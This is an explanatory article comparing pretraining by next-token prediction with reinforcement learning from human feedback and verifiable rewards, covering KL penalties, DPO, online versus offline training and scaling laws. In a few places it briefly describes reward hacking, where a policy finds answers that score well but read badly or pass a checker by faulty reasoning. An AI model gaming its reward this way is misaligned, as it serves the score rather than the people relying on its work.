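# Pretraining by maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning from human feedback: which makes language models more capable and reliable

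## How language models are trained by prediction and by reward

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, and nearly every one in wide use has gone through two kinds of training. In the first, which statisticians call maximum likelihood, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to a vast amount of existing writing. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), draws the scores from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had used RLHF to train the model. Since late 2024, developers have relied more and more on rewards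 from programs that check whether an answer is right.

### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, such as short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 entries in current models. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each entry in the vocabulary being the next token. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

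Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, consists of next-token prediction on a very large body of text. For a text of T tokens, the quantity to bring down is the loss

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_before t)

where x_t is the token at position t and the sum runs over all positions. Take the sentence "The soup is hot" and treat each word as one token. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.20 as an opening, "soup" 0.01 after "The", "is" 0.50 after "The soup", and "hot" 0.10 after "The soup is". The negative natural logarithms are 1.61, 4.61, 0.69 and 2.30. They add up to 9.21, so the loss is 2.30 per token. Half of it comes from "soup", which is fair enough, since nothing in "The" points towards soup. If training lifts "hot" from 0.10 to 0.40, the loss falls to 1.96.

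Developers track the same average on text they have kept out of training. This is the pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. For the soup sentence it is 10, which means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that this number is important enough to publish and that AI developers should use it to compare their models, because he sees the field's many other techniques as mostly ways of using what a good predictor has already learned.

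A base model, which has only been pretrained, has learned to continue documents, and in documents a question is only sometimes followed by its answer. Asked for the capital of France, a base model may well reply with a question about the capital of Germany, even though it has learned the answer, because lists of quiz questions are common on the web. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

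Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this by continuing the same kind of training on different data. Developers collect example conversations in which a request precedes a good answer, mark the speakers' turns with special tokens, and train the model to predict the answers. The loss function stays the same, except that developers usually leave the request's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write replies rather than users' questions. The adjustments to the model are also smaller. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a peak learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) thirty times lower in SFT than in pretraining. Lambert estimates that around a million prompts are enough for an excellent starting point, and that returns diminish quickly after that. Pretraining and SFT both count as imitation because they train the model to reproduce given text.

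### Reward from human comparisons

Imitation requires someone to write a good answer, and it never shows the model an answer marked as bad. RLHF avoids both limits by asking people to compare the model's answers. The classic method has three steps, and its standard example is InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in March 2022.

The recipe opens with SFT on example answers, on the order of 10,000 of them. Next, people look at different answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and developers use these choices to fit a reward model: a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts. The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

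P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers score 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, since only the difference matters, so a score means little by itself. Training lowers −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the comparisons. This is also maximum likelihood, with human choices as the data. The reward in RLHF is therefore itself learned by prediction, and is only as good as the predictions of those choices.

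The last step is reinforcement learning itself, for which InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts. In RL terms, the language model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. It samples answers, the reward model scores each one as a whole rather than token by token, and an algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so. This training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just produced, whereas pretraining and SFT use a fixed dataset.

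Left alone, this process tends to go wrong. The reward model stands in for human preference imperfectly, and a policy that chases its score hard enough can find answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a cost for straying from the model they started with, the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure). The policy π should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

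where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers, π_ref is the starting model, and KL is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over those same answers. Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer. That answer's term is ln 10, or 2.3, and with β set to 0.1 it costs 0.23 points of reward. A large β keeps the policy close to home. A small one leaves more room to gain reward, including in ways nobody wanted.

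### Reward from checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can check the model's output, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with a known solution or by running tests on code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a check instead of a reward model's prediction of what people would prefer, typically giving 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. Lambert and colleagues coined the term in late 2024 in their work on the open model Tülu 3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1.

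RLHF and RLVR can use the same algorithms, but their rewards have different weaknesses. A reward model can misjudge any answer. A checker, barring bugs, is right about what it checks, but it covers a narrower range of tasks, and one that looks only at the final answer will pass a solution reached by faulty reasoning. A checker also doesn't measure whether the explanation was clear or the tone suited the reader. A finding about reward hacking in RLHF therefore might not hold for RLVR and has to be tested there.

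By 2026 the stages of training are less distinct. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, divides current training into pretraining, a middle phase that overlaps with SFT, and finally RL. The middle phase mixes the best web text with worked step-by-step reasoning, so the model already reasons this way when RL begins. Lambert doubts that a "true base model" with minimal reasoning ability still exists. RLVR dominates the last phase and has spread from maths and single programs to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Preference training still shapes style and the responses to the many requests that no program can check.

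Human preferences now also influence training less directly. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with the model under training, which judges answers against written criteria. RL improves both its judging and its answering, using only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists this way, each with SFT followed by RL, and merged them by on-policy distillation. In this method, a single student model writes its own answers, and training pulls its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. Because the student imitates a teacher but does so on its own text, the method doesn't fit clearly under either prediction or reward. Microsoft AI (2026), by contrast, built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1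 without distillation, on the principle that a model should learn its capabilities rather than inherit them, and relied on RL runs of many thousands of steps.

### Why reward comes second

In older uses of RL, such as game playing and robot control, the policy often starts from random parameters and learns by trial and error. A language model that started this way would almost never receive a reward. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random model produces a particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts. Even if a billion different wordings were accepted, it would succeed only about once in 10¹⁶ attempts. For comparison, the RL run for Beam, an October 2026 model from Reflection AI, involved somewhat more than 10⁸ attempts, according to Lambert.

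A model cannot learn from reward if none of its answers succeed. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If every answer scores zero, none is above average, so the parameters do not change.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how much the results of RL depend on the model's starting point. They rewarded several models from Alibaba's open Qwen family for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before RL and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of these, never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before RL and never did afterwards either. When the researchers first used SFT to bring Qwen3-8B up to 43%, RL took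 it to 100%. The model evidently failed at first because it had too little chance of producing the quotation for RL to reward, not because of its size.

Partial credit can reduce the problem. When Clay and colleagues rewarded near misses according to how many edits separated them from the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B rose to nearly 50%, but this method required knowing the exact quotation. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model to find paths through a branching graph, a task it never solved at first. They tried two methods that score each intermediate step by how often attempts continuing from it succeed, so every step scores zero when no attempt succeeds. Using a stronger model for the continuations produced a signal, but the small model still failed. Training worked when they mixed in easier graphs that the small model could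 sometimes solve, though only some kinds of easier graph helped.

These are small models on artificial tasks, but the same problem occurs in real work. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes RL on a 14-billion-parameter model that had to fix real software bugs. After the engineers stabilized the run, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the average reward stayed flat. Pretraining had already given this model considerable ability, but not enough for that task.

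Language models may need less pretraining before RL than standard practice suggests. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RLVR to snapshots saved during training. For the snapshot taken after 4 billion tokens, RL raised the score on grade-school maths problems from about 2% to about 18%. However, some runs on snapshots from between 4 and 10 billion tokens did not improve at all. A fifth of the training text was mathematics, so a model trained on ordinary web pages would probably need more pretraining. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses reward during pretraining itself, by having a model reason about the next token and rewarding it for a correct guess. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this takes a great deal of compute and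 needs a starting model that can already reason.

Developers therefore usually need both prediction and reward, and must decide whether to put additional effort into more text and computing for pretraining, more example answers, more human comparisons, or more problems with checkable solutions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests that, roughly, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training, meaning everything after it, gives the model access to that knowledge. This fits the film quotation well, but it is much less clear whether it still fits when RL takes more computing than pretraining, as Lambert believes it now does on balance.

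### What "capable" and "reliable" mean

A capable model succeeds at tasks such as solving a problem, fixing a bug or finding a path. Researchers usually measure capability by the share of problems the model gets right in one attempt. They also report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Reliability has several parts, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Factual accuracy means that the model's statements are true. Calibration means that its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A reliable model also follows the request, such as keeping to two sentences when asked, and performs consistently on unfamiliar inputs, such as a familiar question in unusual wording or a kind of task absent from its training.

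Neither training method optimises capability or reliability directly. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, and Raschka finds it fascinating how closely this tracks real-world performance. Reward depends on what the reward model or checker measures. Capability and reliability also need not rise together. A model that solves 60% of a set of problems and always sounds certain is more capable than one that solves 50% but flags most of its failures. Someone who can't check the answers might still be better off with the second model.

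## What each objective asks for, and when the two agree

Lowering next-token loss and raising reward both bring the model's distribution over answers closer to a target distribution. The target is the data in maximum likelihood, while in RL with a KL penalty it is the starting model's distribution with extra weight on the answers that earn more reward. The two methods also measure the distance to the target in opposite directions, which matters whenever the model can't match the target exactly.

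### Two directions of divergence

The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The average is over outcomes from the first distribution, so swapping p and q gives a different number. Let p be the distribution behind the training text and q the model. The expected loss on a text is then

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where H(p), the entropy of the data, doesn't depend on the model. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the divergence from data to model, which researchers call forward KL. As Sun (2024) shows in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the same goes for SFT: training on each token of the example answers minimises the forward KL over whole answers.

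Forward KL penalizes omissions heavily. As the model's probability for a text in the data approaches zero, the log ratio grows without limit. Text that the model produces but the data lack raises the loss only indirectly, by taking probability away from text in the data.

Reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), averages over the model's own answers instead. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on reward training for image-generating models, notes that an outcome the model never produces therefore adds zero, however common it is under the target. The penalty is large when the model produces something to which the target gives almost no probability. Lambert uses the standard terms, "mode covering" for forward KL and "mode seeking" for reverse KL, where a mode is a cluster of likely answers.

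Suppose people open a message with "Hello" 49% of the time, "Hi" 49% of the time and the typo "Hlelo" 2% of the time, and that only two crude models are available. The broad model gives these openings probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, and the narrow one gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Forward KL is 0.42 for the broad model and 1.58 for the narrow one, so maximum likelihood selects the broad model, which makes the typo in two messages out of five. Reverse KL is 0.90 for the broad model and 0.63 for the narrow one, so minimizing reverse KL selects the narrow model, which writes "Hi" in only one message out of a hundred. If a model could give exactly 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, both divergences would be zero and either objective would select it.

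### The policy that RLHF aims at

The target in RLHF follows from the objective in a few lines. Write π₀ for the starting model (π_ref in the earlier formula). For one prompt x, the policy π should maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), both terms fit inside a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log { π(y|x) / [π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] }

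This is almost a KL divergence, except that the expression in square brackets doesn't sum to 1 over all answers. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and adds that if the network can't represent π* exactly, maximising J still means finding the policy nearest to π* in reverse KL.

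For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the reward model gives scores of 0, 1 and 2. When β is 1, we multiply the probabilities by e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e² = 7.39 to get 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, then divide by their sum, 2.79, to get the new policy. When β is 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981.

| Answer | Reward | Starting model | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
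|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Second | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Third | 2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to the others by e^(1/β). An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

With no penalty, the best policy would always give the third answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward hacking. The collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible answer, because variety adds nothing to the expected reward.

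In RLVR, all correct answers earn the same reward and get the same multiplier, so they keep their proportions relative to one another. As β shrinks towards zero, the target becomes the starting model with its wrong answers removed. In a toy example from Dymetman, five answers have probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The target gives those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so it still varies among the correct answers.

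A real network can only approximate this target, and when β is small, the objective penalizes some errors much more than others. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies. The first is correct 93% of the time and keeps the three answers in the right proportions. The second is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. With Dymetman's numbers, the second policy has the higher objective once β falls below about 0.06, because its five extra points of accuracy then outweigh its larger KL penalty. Dymetman offers this as a reason for the loss of variety that researchers have measured after RLVR.

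Such narrowing can come from the target itself, not only from the direction of the divergence. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the reward, the starting model and β determine the target's shape, and that common settings, such as a weak penalty, produce concentrated targets whichever direction the penalty uses. The three-answer example fits their argument. At β = 0.25 the target has 97% of its probability on one answer, so even a perfect optimiser would produce a model with that concentration.

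### Reward as evidence

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a prior belief times the likelihood of the evidence gives, after rescaling, an updated belief, called the posterior. Korbak and colleagues treat the starting model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. If the reward for a text is the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive, and β is 1, then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the starting model's texts given that they are inoffensive. In the three-answer example, the odds of the third answer relative to the first start at 2 to 5. Multiplying them by the evidence ratio of 7.4 to 1 raises them to about 3 to 1.

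On this reading, β sets how much weight the evidence gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update and a very weak one as taking the reward to be the absolute truth. Because a learned reward can contain many errors, there is an obvious case for modest updates in RLHF.

The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. RL is one method, and it corresponds to variational inference, which looks for the closest distribution within a limited family. Another is filtering, which has the starting model write several answers and discards the unacceptable ones, without changing the model's parameters. Korbak and colleagues suggest that RL may be the wrong framework here. They argue that maximising reward without a KL term degrades the language, whereas another method of matching a target distribution, which isn't equivalent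 to RL, gets results comparable to RL with the KL penalty.

The algebra is exact, but it describes the optimal policy, which real training runs don't reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Dymetman notes that some recent RLVR methods drop the penalty entirely, and without it the objective no longer defines a posterior. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't yet explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little help in choosing β.

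### Imitating good answers, and compounding error

Imitation and reward can agree when the training data is filtered for correctness. A developer can sample answers from the starting model, keep the correct ones and run SFT on them. This trains toward the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed, which is also what RLVR approaches as β goes to zero. With unlimited samples and a network able to fit that distribution perfectly, the two methods would produce the same policy.

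*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows how the two objectives diverge when those conditions fail. Let u be the policy's probability for an answer divided by the starting model's probability for it. Expected reward depends on u, whereas the SFT objective depends on log u. Because u is always at least 1 + log u, SFT on correct answers raises a lower bound on the expected reward. At the start of training, u is 1, the bound is exact, and both objectives change the parameters in the same direction. Once an answer has become ten times as likely, u is 10 but 1 + log u is only 3.3, so the bound still holds but is a poor estimate of the reward.

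This comparison assumes that the model wrote the example answers itself. Usually people or another model wrote them, which gives imitation a further problem. In pretraining and SFT, the model predicts each token from preceding text that it didn't write. When it generates, it predicts from its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Errors may compound because a mistake creates an unfamiliar context, where further mistakes are more likely.

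As a rough calculation, suppose the model goes wrong with probability ε at each token and never recovers. The probability that it writes T tokens without a mistake is then (1 − ε)^T. If ε is 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. As long as a mistake anywhere in the text is unlikely, the expected number of spoiled tokens is about εT²/2, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that number.

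This argument depends on the assumption that a model never recovers from an error. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested this on language models of its time and found that their output did lose some quality when they generated from their own text. However, the loss was limited and did not grow as the preceding text got longer, apparently because the models tended to recover on their own.

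Those models were tiny by current standards, and for large ones the calculation looks even less plausible. Models now write correct solutions that run to thousands of tokens, which would be nearly impossible if they made fatal errors at a steady rate. A model can write that a step was wrong and redo it, and pretraining includes examples of this because people on the web often correct themselves and each other. But these models have also had RL on their own answers, so their success doesn't prove that imitation alone would have been enough. For large models, the calculation is a poor estimate of how fast errors grow, but compounding error is still a decent reason to train on the model's own output at some stage. RL is one way to do this, and on-policy distillation, which trains a student model on its own text, is another.

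### Fitting preferences without a reinforcement learning loop

If a formula gives the best policy for any reward, perhaps developers can skip the reward model. This is the idea of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They took the formula for π* and solved it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

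Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry formula for human choices uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the two Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the starting model:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)] )

where y_w is the answer that people preferred and y_l the one they rejected. The three-answer example shows that the reward really is in there. At β = 1, the third answer went from 0.20 to 0.53 and the first from 0.50 to 0.18. The logarithms of those ratios are 0.97 and −1.03, and they differ by 2, exactly the gap between the two rewards.

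Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. The full method did at least as well as RLHF in their tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters. Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling.

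DPO is therefore maximum likelihood applied to human choices between answers rather than to text. It differs from imitation in the usual sense because it uses the rejected answers too. It also makes the role of RL in RLHF look doubtful. If one round of likelihood fitting reaches the same optimum, the reward model and the sampling seem to add computation without improving the result.

### Why the detour helps

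Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) began *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* with the strongest case they could make against RL. They compared two ways of training on a fixed set of comparisons. Offline training fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Online training first fits a reward model to them, then uses it to label new answers from the policy. The reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons did, and sampling more answers doesn't add any because no person looks at them.

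They then proved that under ideal conditions the two routes produce the same policy. A policy can itself serve as a scoring rule, with an answer's score being the sum of the log probabilities the policy gives to its tokens. If reward models and policies can express exactly the same scoring rules, maximum likelihood finds the same best-fitting rule whether it fits a reward model or a policy. RL then searches for the policy closest to the distribution implied by that rule, and the policy found by direct fitting matches that distribution exactly. With some further assumptions, the same result holds for DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty.

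In practice online training won anyway. The researchers trained models from the open Pythia family to summarise posts, and had GPT-4o judge how often the summaries beat ones written by people. To make the comparison fair, they used the DPO loss throughout, with identical settings. For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* has these win rates, in per cent:

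| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Offline DPO and online DPO from SFT took the same number of training steps, so extra training doesn't explain the six-point lead. At the smaller size, the reward model improved even a policy that had already trained on the same comparisons, with no new human judgements.

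Swamy and colleagues tested several possible explanations. Better control of the distance from the starting model can't be the full explanation, since both routes used the same penalty. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training moved the smaller model only from 56.1 to 56.6, which suggests that the extra, redundant samples weren't helping by making optimisation easier. A round of online training still lifted the offline policy from 56.8 to 65.2 when all the comparisons came from one SFT model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. This counts against the idea that reward models benefit more from varied data. Reward models did predict held-out human choices better than policies used as scoring rules did, which was a clue, but the reason for this was still unclear.

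Their answer is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks learn simple functions from less data. In their maze example, recognising a good route only requires learning that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, while producing one requires learning the right direction at every junction. A policy used as a scoring rule is harder to learn than a simple judge, because its probability for each token has to reflect how well all the possible continuations will turn out. Online training learns the simple judge first and then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple judge, while offline training searches among all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as a full-sized one, and a much larger one was no better.

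If this is right, online training's advantage should vanish when judging a summary is no easier than writing one. Two experiments tested that with the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In the first, the summaries were two words long, and online training raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a hidden reference summary appears in the model's summary in the same order. A judge would have to know the reference text, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Online training moved the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358.

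The advantage should also disappear with unlimited comparisons, because enough data would determine the right policy everywhere. The available data showed no sign of this. When the researchers varied the size of the dataset in the March 2025 version of the paper, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points, which is wider than the six points in the table.

The explanation fits all these results, but the two tests support it less than they seem to. Errors have almost no room to compound in a two-word summary, so the first test's result also fits the older hypothesis about a model's own mistakes. The ROUGE-L test avoids that problem by keeping the summaries at full length. But a reward model without access to the reference may just be a bad reward model, which wouldn't be expected to help. The results also come from one task and small models, and "online" here meant a round of sampling with the DPO loss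 rather than a long RL run. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this hypothesis. They predict a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as the work of agents, but they did not test such tasks.

The theoretical puzzle applies to RLHF with a fixed set of comparisons. If people keep judging new answers during training, they add information. RLVR also adds information, because running the tests on a new program produces a result that no earlier dataset contained, so there is no reason to expect offline fitting on old answers to perform as well.

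## Why imitation is easier to scale

Running tests on a new program produces new information, but very little at a time. An RL episode (one complete attempt at a task) may end in a single pass or fail, whereas text supplies a target at every token. Developers also have to pay to generate each attempt, and they can predict the results of a larger RL run less accurately than those of more pretraining. These are good reasons to expect imitation to scale more easily, but they don't explain why RL has improved language models so quickly.

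### Bits per token and per episode

An observation can teach a model more if it is more surprising. Seeing an outcome that had probability p provides −log₂ p bits of information. A loss of 1 nat per token (the unit for natural logarithms) is 1.44 bits, so a 1,000-token passage at that loss carries about 1,440 bits. A pass/fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is now the success rate. This peaks at 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, failure is hardly news and the average is about 0.011 bits. At that rate, it would take some 126,000 attempts to match the passage.

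Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares the two kinds of training on an answer that is one token long. In imitation the model gets the right answer, and in RL it only gets a verdict on its own guess. His formulas give these values:

| Success rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass/fail, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
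| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The reward has the higher ceiling once the success rate is above 50%. Patel thinks this helps less than it seems to, because scaling laws suggest that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing, so a model that started at 1 in 100,000 would spend most of its training in the upper rows of the table.

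Real answers are much longer than one token, and in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates how much less information reinforcement learning provides as a result. With 100,000 possible tokens, the next one can carry at most about 16 bits. Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because by then the model can predict much of the text. DeepSeek's R1 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per competition maths problem, so reinforcement learning provided less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt. Overall, he estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

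*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, gives experimental support for this. LoRA leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, so that each weight matrix W becomes W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are thin matrices with few entries. If RL supplies so little information, a tiny add-on should be able to hold all of it. In RL on competition maths with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an add-on of 3 million parameters did as well as training the whole model. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. In SFT on large datasets, by contrast, small add-ons fell behind when they ran out of capacity.

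This is consistent with the information argument but doesn't prove it. Small add-ons also matched full training in SFT on small and medium datasets, and RL's changes to a model might be compact for some other reason.

The one-bit limit applies most directly to RLVR. In RLHF, the reward model outputs a number, which can carry more than one bit about how the reward model scores an answer. But people's comparisons limit how much that number can carry about their preferences, and each choice between two answers provides at most one bit.

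### The price of an attempt

Pretraining uses text that already exists, so the model can process all the positions in a passage at once. In RL, the model has to write every attempt one token at a time, which is slow because the computer must move the model's parameters through memory again for each token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes RL as doubly inefficient because tokens take longer to produce and thousands of them yield only one number for the loss.

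*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 maths problems per batch in its standard set-up, with 16 attempts at each and room for about 14,000 tokens per attempt. The model could write about 11 million tokens per batch for at most 768 bits of reward.

Many of those attempts can be useless. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, as the film-quotation experiment showed, or from a group that all succeed. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group will fail 85% of the time. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they left both kinds of group out of the loss and stopped training on any problem that the model had solved in at least 90% of attempts.

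Rare successes also make the updates erratic. If the success rate is 1 in 1,000 on every problem, a batch of 768 attempts contains no success 46% of the time. When a batch contains one success, that attempt dominates the update, which also reinforces whatever was lucky or irrelevant in it. Pretraining is noisy too, but Patel points out that the noise comes late, after the model has learned most of what is predictable. What remains includes sentences like "Bob's favorite color is", where the ending depends on which Bob the text is about. Larger batches average out noise in both kinds of training, but in RL a larger batch means generating more attempts.

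### Forecasting a larger run

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that pretraining loss follows a power law,

L(x) ∝ x^(−α)

where x is the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the amount of computing. The relationship is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and *Scaling laws*, an introduction to the subject, notes that it holds over many orders of magnitude. The exponent for parameters was about 0.076, according to *LLM scaling laws and the $680 billion question*, so a model ten times as large has a loss about 16% lower. On this law, halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The returns are poor, but a developer can predict them.

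Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the law in 2022 with a formula for the number of parameters N and training tokens D together:

L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and a finite dataset. For a fixed amount of computing, the researchers recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio people now call Chinchilla-optimal, after their model.

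Developers no longer follow the ratio. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, report that leading models train on up to 100 times as much text as it recommends. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards, including for sampling in RL. The power laws have held up better. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that they carry over from one generation of technology to the next because they treat compute as an abstract quantity of work, leaving out many details of how the work is done. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, proposes that part of the pattern arises because a model has to represent many more features than its layers have dimensions. In this account, the features interfere with one another, and the resulting loss is inversely proportional to the width of the layers.

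RL had no comparable forecasting method when Khatri and colleagues began their study, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (an hour of work by one AI chip). They found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve as the amount of computing C increases:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. For their best recipe, B was about 2, so a run achieves 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

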